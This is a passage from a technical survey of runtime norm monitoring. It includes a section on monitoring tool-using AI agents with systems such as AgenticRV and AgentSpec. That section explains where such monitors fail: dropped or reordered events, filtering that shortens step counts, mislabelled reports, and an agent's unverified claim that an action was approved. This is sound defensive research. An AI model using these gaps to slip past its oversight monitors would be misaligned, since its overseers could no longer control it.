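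*Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus* (Elakehal, Montali and Padget, 2014) uses the event calculus to treat a norm's status as one more fact that events can change. The status can be "pending", "satisfied" or "violated". For example, one norm forbids anyone to become a manager until at least 1,500 time units after becoming a team leader. The norm is pending at first. When a team leader becomes a manager, it becomes satisfied if enough time has passed and violated if not.

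Their main example is an online shop with these rules:

- The seller must register each order.
- The customer may pay only after ordering.
- A customer who has paid online may not also pay by cheque, and vice versa.
- The seller must ship the goods within 480 time units of payment.

They compare two runs, which they call traces. The table gives the time at which each event was complete for everyone involved:

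| Event | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order placed | 21 | 21 |
| Order registered | 30 | never |
| Payment online | 32 | 32 |
| Payment by cheque | never | 50 |
| Goods shipped | 180 | 600 |

Trace 1 complies with every rule. In trace 2, the customer pays twice, the goods leave 568 time units after the online payment, and the seller never registers the order.

The monitor detects the double payment when it happens, at time 50. It could in principle detect the late shipment just after the deadline passes at time 512. But Elakehal and colleagues let a norm change status only when an event occurs, and trace 2 contains no event between times 50 and 600. The monitor would therefore report the late shipment at time 600, 88 time units after the deadline, unless the designer adds regular clock ticks as events.

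It is less clear whether the unregistered order violates the rule, because the rule sets no deadline. Elakehal and colleagues count it as a violation because the trace ends without a registration. Under the three-valued definition, the verdict would be inconclusive, since the seller could still register the order. Their verdict makes sense if the sale is complete, but would be premature if it is still in progress.

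### An AI agent that repairs systems

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) applies runtime monitoring to AI agents with a system called AgenticRV. The main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostics, making a checkpoint, applying a fix and sending a report to someone outside the organisation.

The simple checkpoint norm is weak because once the agent has made one checkpoint, it may apply fixes forever, even if the saved copy is months old. Ferrando's norm allows a fix only if the agent received approval at most six steps ago and completed a checkpoint at most three steps ago. These limits are for testing and do not come from a real organisation.

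Requesting an operation and completing it count as separate steps. The monitor counts approvals and checkpoints only when they are complete, because an unfinished checkpoint protects nobody. It checks fixes when the agent requests them, while there is still time to stop them. A typical run might look like this:

| Event | Steps since approval | Steps since checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Approval complete | 0 | none yet |
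| Diagnostics requested | 1 | none yet |
| Diagnostics complete | 2 | none yet |
| Checkpoint requested | 3 | none yet |
| Checkpoint complete | 4 | 0 |
| Fix requested | 5 | 1 |

The fix complies with the norm. If the agent had collected diagnostics twice, the approval would be seven steps old and the monitor would reject the fix. The monitor only has to store two ages, so an automaton for this norm would need at most 40 states.

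The verdicts also differ from those of Bauer and colleagues, for whom "violated" is permanent. With a permanent verdict, an agent that requested a fix too early could never apply one, even after making a checkpoint. Ferrando's monitor instead checks anew at each step whether the current request is allowed, and a log records the rejected attempts.

AgenticRV can combine monitors that work in different ways. Adapters collect events from the agent's own software, its tools and other agents, and convert them to a common format. Each monitor receives only the information it needs, in a form it can process. AgenticRV then translates the monitors' verdicts into a shared vocabulary, such as "permit" and "reject". In the experiments, it blocked any request that at least one monitor rejected.

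Ferrando tested two monitors together. A temporal monitor called Reelay checked approvals and checkpoints, and rejected any report labelled as containing secrets. It did not see the report itself. A short program checked where each report was going and searched its text for a specific marker of a secret key. A script, not a language model, made 34 requests, of which six were unsafe:

| Monitors in use | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests blocked |
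|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Reelay only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report checker only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

Reelay missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report checker missed the two fixes without a valid approval. The monitors therefore complement each other, but Ferrando designed the unsafe requests to test these particular rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often the monitors would catch real misbehaviour.

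In another test, Reelay and a separately written program for the same norm agreed on all 5,910 verdicts for sequences of up to four events. Such short sequences can't test an approval limit of six steps, so Ferrando also tried 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages around the limits, and Reelay was right every time. In four other runs, a small language model chose the actions. AgenticRV blocked a fix without approval, a fix with an outdated approval and a report containing a secret, and it let the fourth run, which was compliant, finish.

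The delays were small. A minimal agent program took 0.22 milliseconds by itself and 1.33 milliseconds with AgenticRV and one monitor. But the monitor returned an answer immediately without checking anything, so the second figure doesn't include the time needed to evaluate a norm.

### Rules that run before each action

AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, is closer to the one-step program. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The trigger is usually an action the agent is about to take, so it corresponds to F, and the conditions correspond to C. A rule for the checkpoint norm would have "apply a fix" as its trigger, "no checkpoint exists" as its condition and "stop" as its response.

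The language has no operators such as "until" or "since". Conditions are Python functions that can examine the agent's earlier steps, so they can still depend on the past, but the designer has to program this by hand. In return, the rules are easy to read and fast to check. Evaluating the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for about 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten AgentSpec rules on three kinds of agent. In simulated household tasks, an agent without the rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as those likely to break something. With the rules it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. A driving system with the rules obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

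The results for agents that write code are harder to interpret. The paper reports that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe programs, but in its detailed results the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agents tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agents' code did not contain the flaw in question. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

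### What can go wrong

A monitor can apply a norm correctly and still give the wrong verdict if its input is wrong. Missing events are a common cause. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied a temporal monitor to recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two security benchmarks for AI agents. The recordings contained hardly any approvals, timestamps or state changes. If a norm requires approval before a payment and no recording includes approvals, every payment looks like a violation. The temporal norms therefore only flagged risky actions, which a keyword list could have done equally well. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), these norms raised alarms in 29.3% of the harmless runs.

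Events can also disappear in a live system. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), which studies the servers that connect AI agents to tools, describes a case where a tool ran successfully but its result did not get back to the agent properly. If this happened to a checkpoint and the monitor relied on the returned result, it would reject a safe fix. A missing record of a fix is worse, because the monitor would overlook a real violation.

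A record can also lack a detail the monitor needs. Ferrando tested a norm under which the agent may send a report on an incident only if someone has approved that incident. When the events no longer showed which incident they belonged to, the monitor allowed a report on one incident after approval of another. When the monitor saw only the reporting tool and not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports in the test.

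Filtering out even irrelevant events can change a verdict when a norm limits the age of an approval in steps. Suppose the agent collects diagnostics twice, so its approval is seven steps old when it requests a fix. If the designer filters out the diagnostics to save time, the monitor counts only three steps and allows the fix. A limit in minutes would avoid this problem.

*Events in the wrong order* are especially harmful to a monitor with permanent verdicts. If an agent applies a fix and then makes a checkpoint, but the records arrive in reverse, the checkpoint automaton moves to Safe and stays there. AgenticRV processes events in the order they arrive, which Ferrando assumes is correct. Simultaneous requests cause a related problem. Suppose a norm allows only one fix per checkpoint and two agents request a fix at the same time. If the monitor checks both requests before either fix is complete,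 it may allow both. To prevent this, the system has to finish handling one request before it checks the next.

Inaccurate tool descriptions can mislead any monitor that relies on them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares tools' descriptions with their code and finds that some tools lack advertised functions, while others have undocumented side effects. If the designer has replaced an outcome clause with a condition based on the tool's description, the monitor will miss undocumented side effects. The one-step program avoids this as long as it observes the new state directly instead of predicting it. For the same reason, a monitor should not treat an agent's statement that someone has approved an action as proof of approval.

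*Vague norms* are a problem even with perfect records. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots from instructions such as "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results". The resulting rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A handwritten rule listed the objects that may get wet and stopped the robot from pouring onto anything else. The model's rules were sometimes too narrow as well. Given examples of important system files that an agent should not delete, it sometimes protected only those files. A better model would probably write better rules, but a vague norm would still leave unclear which cases its author had in mind.

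A language model can also judge vague terms while the system is running. *MENTOR* uses one to turn ordinary-language tool outputs into facts, which an exact procedure then checks against the norms. This lets a monitor check norms that no simple program could evaluate, but a wrong label leads to a wrong verdict, as with the mislabelled report that Reelay let through.

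## Testing whether a monitor sees enough

A monitor that observes only part of a run may be unable to detect whether an agent has broken a norm, even if the monitor works correctly. A speed camera, for example, measures a car only as it drives past and may not show whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. In 2013, Bulling and colleagues worked out a test that a designer can use before the system runs to check whether a monitor's observations are enough for a given norm.

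### The runs a monitor cannot rule out

The test describes a monitor by the set of candidate runs it has for each run that could occur. The candidates are all the runs that the monitor's observations do not rule out. The monitor reports a violation only if every candidate violates the norm, and compliance only if every candidate complies. If some candidates comply and others do not, it cannot decide.

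The three-state system from the same paper moves from q0 to q1 or q2 and then returns to q0, and the norm forbids q2. A monitor that observes only the first step reports a violation if the system moves to q2, because every candidate then includes that visit. If the system moves to q1, one candidate never visits q2 and all the others visit it later, so the monitor misses any violation that follows.

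Bulling and colleagues define several properties that a monitor may have:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | The actual run is always one of the candidates |
| Ideal | The actual run is always the only candidate |
| Sound for a norm | Whenever the monitor reports a violation, there is one |
| Complete for a norm | Whenever there is a violation, the monitor reports it |
| Sufficient for a norm | The monitor is both sound and complete |

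The monitor that observes only the first step is correct and sound, but not complete.

Every correct monitor is sound, because it reports a violation only when all the candidate runs violate the norm, and the actual run is one of them. Its designer therefore only has to test whether it is complete. A noisy camera may not be correct, because it can record a car that was never there. This error may rule out the actual run and cause a false alarm.

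The paper treats compliance as the positive result, so it calls a false alarm a "false negative" and a wrong report of compliance a "false positive". This can mislead readers, because most writers on detection use the two terms the other way around.

### Two cars at a bottleneck

An ideal monitor is sufficient for every norm, but a particular norm may need much less. The paper's main example has two cars and a narrow stretch of road. Each car is in front of the stretch, on it or past it, and in each step it can wait or move forward by one position. Under the norm, the car from the left may not enter the stretch in the next step if both cars are in front of it, and the two cars may never be on the stretch at the same time.

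One monitor checks whether the left car is ever past the stretch when the right car is not. If so, a violation has certainly occurred, because the left car must have entered the stretch while both cars were in front of it or joined the right car on it. However, this monitor misses the run in which both cars enter and leave together. The left car is never ahead in that run, so the monitor gives the same result as it does for runs that comply.

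Bulling and colleagues then combine three simple monitors. Each looks at the step in which the left car enters the stretch, and checks one thing about the right car:

- The *waiting check* asks whether the right car stays in front of the stretch.
- The *staying check* asks whether it is on the stretch and stays there.
- The *entering check* asks whether it enters in the same step.

If the left car never enters, all three answers are "yes" by default. Since the left car can enter only once, five combinations of answers are possible:

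| What happens | Waiting check | Staying check | Entering check | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left car never enters | yes | yes | yes | obeyed |
| It enters while the right car waits in front | yes | no | no | violated |
| It enters while the right car stays on the stretch | no | yes | no | violated |
| Both cars enter together | no | no | yes | violated |
| It enters as the right car leaves, or later | no | no | no | obeyed |

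Each row is a class of runs that the combined monitor cannot tell apart. For example, it does not detect how long either car waited. But no row contains both compliant and violating runs, so the combined monitor is sufficient.

None of the three checks can detect a violation alone. If the waiting check returns "yes", the left car may have entered illegally or not at all. If it returns "no", the left car may have entered illegally or after the right car had left. The other two checks have the same problem. Any two of the checks together miss one kind of violation. For example, without the entering check, the monitor can't distinguish a run in which both cars enter together from one in which the left car waits its turn.

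### What a monitor has to separate

The same reasoning works for any monitor that sorts runs into classes and cannot distinguish the runs within a class. Such a monitor is sufficient exactly when no class contains both compliant and violating runs.

To prove this, first suppose a class is mixed. It then contains a violating run with a compliant run among its candidates, so the monitor does not report the violation. Now suppose no class is mixed. Every violating run then belongs to a class containing only violating runs, so the monitor reports it. A compliant run never causes a report, because it is one of its own candidates.

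A monitor based on a single yes-or-no question sorts runs into only two classes. Unless all runs comply with the norm or all violate it, such a monitor is sufficient only if its question is equivalent to whether the agents obeyed the norm. In theory, a designer can always use that question, but the available sensors may not provide enough information to answer it. Combining simple questions is more practical, since n questions can separate runs into up to 2ⁿ classes.

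The monitor needs to keep the answers separate. Suppose exactly one of two doors must be open. Two sensors, one on each door, are enough to check this. A single sensor that shows only whether both doors are open is not enough, because it gives the same reading when one door is open, which is allowed, as when both are closed, which is a violation.

Whether a monitor is sufficient also depends on the model. In the simplified station with the ticket machine on the platform, a camera that shows only the passenger's location is sufficient for the ban on riding without a ticket, because a passenger who buys a ticket is on the platform for two states and a fare dodger for only one. This works only because nobody in the model can wait on the platform. If a real fare dodger waits there for one step before boarding, the monitor will wrongly report that they complied.

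A combined monitor is not sufficient if some combination of answers fits both a violating run and a compliant one. A program can search for such a combination by checking them one at a time, so it needs only polynomial memory even if there are very many. Bulling and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when LTL formulas describe the norm and the questions, which makes it about as hard as LTL model checking. It is no easier because a monitor that observes nothing puts all runs in one class, so it is sufficient only if every run complies or every run violates the norm, and checking this requires model checking.

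They also show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any selection from a given set of monitors is sufficient. If some selection is sufficient, so is the full set, because adding a monitor can split a class but never merge classes. Choosing a smaller selection therefore matters only if monitors use resources.

### How long detection may take

The candidates in this test are complete, infinite runs, so a monitor can count as sufficient even if it takes years to detect a violation. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) cover a stricter property called diagnosability, which requires detection within a fixed number of steps.

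At each moment, the monitor compares the observations so far with all the runs that would have produced them. It knows that a violation has occurred if every one of these runs already contains one. Suppose the violation itself is invisible, but the monitor can see a light that is always green in runs without a violation. The notes contain four examples that fit this description:

| What the light does if there is a violation | When the monitor knows |
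|---|---|
| It goes off during the violation | immediately |
| It stays green for one more step, then turns red for good | after two steps |
| It turns red at some point, however late | eventually, with no fixed limit |
| It stays green forever | never |

In the third case, the monitor would pass Bulling and colleagues' test but would be little use to anyone who needs to act quickly.

A system is not diagnosable within D steps if one run contains a violation, another contains none up to D steps after that point, and the monitor's observations of the two runs are identical until then. A program can search for such a pair by running two copies of the model side by side, which takes polynomial time in the size of the model and the delay D. This test is easier than the test for sufficiency because the model already marks each violation, for example with a violation atom, and the monitor's observations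 are simple facts about each step. For a complicated norm, adding these marks can make the model much larger.

Sometimes a designer wants the opposite property, opacity, which means that an observer can never be certain that a secret event has occurred. For instance, a hospital may want a monitor to detect unauthorised access to records without revealing that a patient has had a particular test. Testing for opacity is PSPACE-complete, according to Bollig, so it is probably harder than testing for diagnosability.

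### Changing the norm to suit the monitor

If the available monitors are not sufficient, the designer can add sensors or change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) develops a method for changing norms that have triggers and deadlines.

A monitor can be described by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state. It cannot tell two states apart if the answers are the same for both, and it cannot tell two runs apart if their answers match at every step. The monitor is perfect for a norm if it can always decide whether a run complies with it. This is guaranteed if the designer can define the norm's trigger, what it forbids and its deadline using only those questions.

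In their example, the speed limit on part of a ring road is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph. A camera there can distinguish only speeds above 70 mph from lower ones. The best norm for this camera bans speeds above 70 mph:

| Speed | Original norm | What the camera shows | New norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | obeyed | 70 mph or less | obeyed |
| 70 mph | violated | 70 mph or less | obeyed |
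| 80 mph | violated | more than 70 mph | violated |

What is lost is the ability to penalise anyone who drives at 70 mph.

As Alechina and colleagues define it, an approximation of a norm uses only questions that the monitor can answer. Every run that violates the approximation must also violate the original norm, so no agent is punished unfairly. An approximation is optimal if it catches every violation that any other approximation catches.

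To construct the optimal approximation of a prohibition, the designer replaces each part with something the monitor can check:

1. The new trigger occurs only when the monitor can be certain that the original trigger has occurred.
2. The new norm forbids only what the monitor can be certain the original norm forbids.
3. The new deadline arrives as soon as the original deadline might have arrived.

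The rescue team may not build a shelter between a shock and the all-clear. Suppose the monitor can detect the all-clear only by a siren that is also used for tests. The optimal approximation ends the ban at the first siren after the shock. If that siren is a test and the team then starts building, the monitor misses a violation. If the ban continued after the siren, the monitor might penalise a team that had waited for a genuine all-clear.

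For an obligation, the designer makes the same change to the trigger but reverses the other two. The monitor treats an agent as having complied if the agent might have done what it had to do, and treats the deadline as reached only when that is certain. In another example from the paper, a lecturer must give students feedback on time. A program cannot easily judge the quality of the feedback. It can check that the message includes a grade and some text on each part of the assignment, though a lecturer could pass this check with meaningless text.

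An approximation must work in every model consistent with background facts, such as that a car has only one speed at a time, so it cannot depend on accidental features of the current model. In the station, for example, the optimal approximation for the location camera forbids nothing, because no single image shows whether a passenger has a ticket. The camera was sufficient in the simplified model only because nobody could wait on the platform, and the method ignores such patterns. It therefore misses violations that a monitor could detect according to the first test, but it does not fail as soon as passengers behave in a new way.

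The method can take exponential time, since each extra question can double the number of combinations of answers. Alechina and colleagues show that a much faster method is unlikely. Finding the best approximation is at least as hard as Craig interpolation, which takes two formulas, the first implying the second, and finds a third that follows from the first, implies the second and uses only their shared vocabulary. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, the shortest such formula is sometimes exponentially long. Even writing down the new norm could then be impractical, though norms with only a few relevant facts should cause no trouble.

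One objection to changing the norm is that designers often have no authority to do so. A company cannot rewrite a privacy law just because its monitor cannot recognise personal data, and one party to a contract cannot drop a duty just because it is hard to check. A speed camera's limited accuracy also does not make it safe to drive at 70 mph.

The designer can partly meet this objection by keeping the original norm and using the approximation only for automatic fines. Driving at 70 mph would remain illegal, and a court could still consider other evidence after a crash. But if drivers learn how the camera works, many will probably treat 70 mph as the real limit. Alechina and colleagues point out that agents deciding whether to comply need to know which norms are actually in force.

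The method also assumes that false alarms are worse than missed violations. That makes sense for fines, but less sense for preventing irreversible harm, where the designer may prefer to flag anything that could be a violation. With this camera, that would mean flagging every car, including those at 60 mph, so only a better camera would help.

### Monitoring with incomplete information

More recent work builds monitors that account for what they cannot observe while the system is running. By contrast, a standard LTL monitor treats any fact missing from its input as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) illustrates the problem with a rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. One rule forbids the rover to return to base unless there is gamma radiation. The rover detects gamma radiation and correctly returns, but the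 monitor cannot distinguish gamma from alpha and beta radiation. Gamma radiation is therefore missing from the monitor's input, and a standard monitor raises a false alarm.

They solve this by specifying which facts the monitor cannot tell apart, and by recording "known to be true" and "known to be false" separately. A group of indistinguishable facts is known to be true only if all of them are true, and known to be false only if all are false. Otherwise the monitor has no information about any of them. In the rover example, the verdict is then "unknown", with the added information that the monitor will never be able to confirm compliance.

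The monitor can give six verdicts. Three are final: satisfied, violated and permanently undefined. The other three mean "unknown" and differ in whether the monitor could still reach "satisfied", "violated" or both. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a standard monitor with full information would give the same verdict.

However, this monitor is sometimes too cautious. Suppose the rover must send a warning if a barrel has a cut or a rust stain, and the monitor cannot tell the two apart. If there is a cut but no stain, the two facts have different values, so the monitor has no information about either. It cannot tell that the rule applies, even though a camera that confuses cuts with stains would show that the barrel has a mark. A monitor based on candidate runs could use that information. Ferrando and Malvone also let the monitor use limited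 resources to tell some of the facts apart.

#### Assumptions about the system

A monitor can also use a model of the system to reason about what it cannot observe. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta) develops this approach for LTL. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends it to exact times and to observations whose times are uncertain.

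One of their examples works as follows, with a cabinet added to make it concrete. Nobody may open the cabinet in the first 20 minutes, and the monitor cannot see it. However, the cabinet has a time lock that keeps it shut for ten minutes each time someone sets it, and the monitor knows roughly when this happens:

| Someone sets the lock | The cabinet is certainly shut |
|---|---|
| at minute 0 | until minute 10 |
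| between minutes 6 and 7 | until minute 16 |
| between minutes 15 and 16 | until minute 25 |

The periods overlap, so at minute 16, four minutes before the ban ends, the monitor can report that the norm is satisfied without ever observing the cabinet. Without the assumption about the lock, it could never reach a verdict, because someone might have opened the cabinet unseen.

The conclusion is reliable only if the assumption is true. Cimatti and colleagues therefore add a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that contradict the assumption. If the monitor could observe the cabinet and found it open five minutes after someone set the lock, it would report "out-of-model". But if the lock fails and none of the monitor's observations reveal this, it will still report "satisfied". An assumption is therefore safer if the monitor can check it independently.

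A monitor can also be uncertain about numbers. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) treats a norm as a formula that the monitor solves again as each observation arrives, so a symbol can stand for a missing value. Suppose a robot may carry at most 20 kg. It picks up a box of unknown weight x, then a 5 kg box, and then puts the first box down. It now carries x + 5 − x = 5 kg, so it complies whatever the first box weighed. Whether it complied earlier depends on x, but an assumption that no box weighs more than 15 kg would show that it did. The formulas can grow as the run continues, but for some kinds of data, including true-or-false values, the paper gives ways to simplify them so that the monitor needs only constant memory.

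#### Probabilities

All these monitors treat very unlikely and likely candidates alike. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, assign probabilities to what the monitor may have missed. A trace expression describes the permitted sequences of events, and can express patterns that no finite automaton can, such as matching every "push" with a later "pop". The probabilistic version adds the probability of each possible next event.

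In their example, a rover on Mares receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is driving itself, the message has a 90% chance of being a routine signal, a 5% chance of being an order to go at maximum speed, a 3% chance of being an order to stop, and a 2% chance of being an order to go slowly. A message lost during this time therefore has a 3% chance of having been an order to stop. Suppose a norm forbids the rover to keep driving after such an order. If it drives on after losing a message, a monitor based on candidate runs can only report that it cannot decide whether the rover violated the norm, while a monitor that also uses these probabilities can add that a violation is unlikely.

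Probabilities need careful interpretation when agents can break the rules. In another example, the monitor misses the first message, which was A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It then observes a message that the rules allow only after A. The probability of A is still 70% because, as Ancona and colleagues explain, the first message may have been B and the second a violation.

The chance of a violation also depends on how often agents send this message illegally, so we cannot conclude that it is 30%. Suppose they send it 60% of the time after A, as in the example, and 1% of the time after B. The legal sequence then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the illegal one 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. Given that the monitor has observed the message, the chance of a violation is 0.003 / 0.423, or about 0.7%. A monitor therefore needs an estimate of how common violations are, which the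 rules alone do not provide.

The number of possibilities also grows quickly. Each lost message to the Mars rover has four possible contents, so ten in a row could have more than a million explanations. A program can merge explanations that leave the rover in the same mode if the norm depends only on that mode, but not if it depends on how the rover got there. The method also needs a count of the missed events, which is easy to get when messages arrive every 30 minutes but harder when agents can act at any time. Ancona and colleagues have built a proof of concept but leave for future work an analysis of how much computation the method needs, tests in real systems and a closer comparison with norm monitoring.

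## Inferring actions and states that nobody observed

Legal authorities rarely see a black-market sale, but they can detect the money laundering that follows. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* uses this example to show that an action the monitor missed may still leave traces. Criado and Such's monitor infers the missing actions from those it observes, rather than relying on added sensors or a changed norm.

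The monitor infers unobserved actions and states from the action descriptions. A robot seen moving from office a to office b must have been in a just before, because that is the action's precondition, and must be in b just after, because that is its effect. If the monitor has a robot's location at two consecutive moments, it can search for a move that explains the change.

### What the monitor knows

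The monitor stores its knowledge as a partial state, which is a list of facts known to be true and facts known to be false. Anything not on the list is unknown. The facts known after a step depend on whether the monitor saw every agent act:

- If it missed at least one action, it knows the effects of the actions it saw in this step and the preconditions of the actions it sees in the next step.
- If it saw every action, it also keeps all the earlier facts that those actions did not change.

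The first rule discards most earlier facts because an unseen action might have changed them. Both rules use the next step's observations, so the monitor is always one step late in working out what happened.

In the office example, the only cameras are in the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The monitor has the starting positions of r1 (in a), r2 (in d) and r3 (in e). In the first step, r1 moves to b while r2 and r3 both move to a, and the monitor detects only r1's move. In the second step, it detects r1's move from b to c and r3's move from a to b, but not r2's move from a to e.

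From these observations, the monitor can infer that between the two steps r1 was in b and not in a, and r3 was in a. It has no information about r2 yet.

### Filling the gaps

The exhaustive method considers all the unseen agents together:

1. List every combination of actions that the unseen agents could have performed, with one action for each agent.
2. Remove the combinations that contradict the known facts before or after the step, and those whose actions could not happen at the same time.
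3. If an action appears in every remaining combination, conclude that it happened.
4. Add the preconditions and effects of these actions to the partial states, and check the norms again.

r2 could have gone from d to a or e. r3 could have gone from e to a, d or f, but it was in office a afterwards, so it must have gone there. The two remaining combinations both include this move, so the monitor concludes that r3 made it. Since r1 was in office a when the step began, r3 broke the norm against entering occupied offices.

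The monitor can also rule out that r2 was in b, c or f after the first step, because neither of r2's possible moves leads there. It can't determine whether r2 was in a or e. It also can't determine whether r2 broke the norm in the second step, since r2 had a permitted move from each of these two offices.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten unseen robots with three possible moves each have 59,049 combinations. Criado and Such give the worst-case complexity as n^(d × i), where n is the number of agents, d is the number of action types, and i is the largest number of ways to fill in an action's variables, such as the robot and the two offices.

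Their approximate method considers each agent separately:

```
repeat:
    for each unseen agent:
        list the actions that fit the known facts
        if there is only one:
            record that the agent performed it
            add its precondition and effect to the known facts
until there is nothing new to record
for each unseen agent with several possible actions:
    if all of them are forbidden:
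        report that the agent broke a norm
```

The loop repeats because one agent's action may rule out another's. With ten robots and three moves each, a pass checks only 30 moves. The worst-case amount of computation is n² × d × i.

The approximate method can miss conclusions that depend on several agents at once. Suppose an unobserved robot either swept the floor or helped lift a table. Lifting the table takes two robots, and no other robot was able to help. The exhaustive method rules out lifting, which leaves sweeping. The approximate method keeps both possibilities because it doesn't check which actions can happen together.

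Neither method uses all the information the cameras provide. The definitions don't rule out a move even when a camera would have recorded it and no recording exists. The algorithm reconstructs each step only once. Suppose the monitor sees r2 leave f in the third step, and r2 could have reached f from e but not from a. Then r2 must have gone to e in the first step, but the monitor doesn't revise that step.

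### A violation the example overlooks

The paper states that without reconstruction, the monitor detects no violation in the example. This is true of the first step, where the only visible move is r1's into an empty office, but not of the second. There, r3's move into b also breaks the norm, and the monitor can detect this without reconstruction because it observes r3 entering b and observed r1 arriving there one step earlier.

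The algorithm checks each step only after the next one, so it has not yet checked r3's second move when the example ends, which may explain the oversight. The oversight doesn't affect the two methods, but it changes what the example shows about them. A monitor without reconstruction would catch r3 from the same camera image that reveals its earlier move, so reconstruction reveals only one additional offence for r3. Reconstruction matters more for r2, which the cameras never see.

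### Identified, discovered and possible violations

Criado and Such call a violation "identified" if the monitor knows which forbidden action the agent performed, and "discovered" if it knows only that the agent must have performed some forbidden action. r3's move into a is an identified violation. r2's violation is discovered, because r2 went to either a or e, and both were occupied when the step began. Only the approximate method reports discovered violations, although the same test would be easy to add to the exhaustive one.

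An identified violation can justify a specific penalty because the monitor has determined both the act and the rule it broke. A discovered violation can also justify one if every possible action would carry the same penalty. If the penalties differ, Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should assume the agent broke the least important norm. They also mention banning the agent, stopping it, or watching it more closely. Closer watching seems the easiest to justify, since it does little harm to an innocent agent and may reveal which act took place.

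The missing detail can matter even when only one norm is involved. If r2 went to a, it ended up in the same office as r3, but if it went to e, it was alone. A fine for breaking the rule could be the same in both cases, but compensation for a collision would have to depend on where r2 went.

Discovered violations should also be treated carefully because the agent may have had no lawful option. The system discovers a violation when every action the agent may have taken, given the observations, is forbidden. For r2, this was because no lawful action was available. In other cases, the agent could have acted lawfully, but later observations show that it did not. The system should therefore check which actions were available to an agent before penalising it.

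In a third kind of case, the monitor detects an action but cannot determine whether the norm's condition held. Suppose r3 goes to f in the first step instead of a, a camera detects it leaving f in the second, and r1 returns from b to a. The monitor detects r1 entering a, but r2 may have been in either a or e, and r1 broke the norm only in the first case. The monitor reports nothing, because it applies a norm only if the known facts guarantee the condition. A designer could instead record a possible violation and look for evidence of where r2 was.

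*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) also allows for this kind of doubt. It checks incomplete business records by looking for missing events that would make them comply. A record is strongly compliant if it needs no additions, conditionally compliant if some additions would make it comply, and non-compliant if none would.

One example is a simplified procedure for getting a permit to stay in Italy. One record shows a person arriving, obtaining an identity certificate at an unknown time, and receiving the permit. This record is conditionally compliant because the person may have obtained the certificate after arriving and then presented it in a step that nobody logged. Another record shows both the certificate and a check of documents. These belong to alternative routes through the procedure, so the record cannot comply, whatever events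 are missing from it.

A missing step in a log may have been skipped or just not recorded. Chesani and colleagues therefore let the designer mark each activity as always, never or possibly observable. Suppose a payment requires approval, and the record shows a payment but no approval. The record is non-compliant if approvals are always observable, and conditionally compliant if they are only possibly observable. The same labels would let the robots' monitor rule out unrecorded moves past a working camera. *Completing Workflow Traces Using Action Languages* also reconstructs business records from a model of the procedure, using both logged activities and logged data, such as whether the applicant is a foreigner.

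### How much reconstruction helps

Criado and Such tested both methods in simulations and compared them with an ordinary monitor, which uses only observed actions. The first set of simulations used the office example with 3 to 500 offices, 2 to 250 robots and random corridors. They ran each 100-step simulation 100 times. The second set used random actions and norms, with up to 500 agents and 50 actions, and they ran it 1,000 times. The table shows the percentage of violations detected. For the approximate method, the first number is for identified violations and the second is for discovered ones.

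| Cameras or actions observed | Robots: ordinary | Robots: approximate | Random norms: ordinary | Random norms: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2 | 36 + 8 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 18 | 50 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 35 | 62 + 6 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 49 | 70 + 2 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 65 | 78 + 2 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 + 0 | 100 | 100 + 0 |

According to the paper, the approximate method detected on average 39% more violations than the ordinary monitor in the robot simulations and 74% more in the random ones. These are relative gains. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, for example, the share of violations detected rose from 31% to 52%.

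In the random simulations, a monitor that observed no actions still detected 44% of violations. It could always tell when an agent did nothing, so it always knew which agents had acted. This assumption is realistic for a computer network, where a monitor may detect that a machine sent data without being able to read the data, but less realistic for robots in unmonitored rooms.

The exhaustive method was too slow for most of these simulations, so Criado and Such compared it with the approximate one in small systems, with two to five robots or one to five random agents:

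| Cameras or actions observed | Robots: ordinary | Robots: exhaustive | Robots: approximate | Random norms: ordinary | Random norms: exhaustive | Random norms: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
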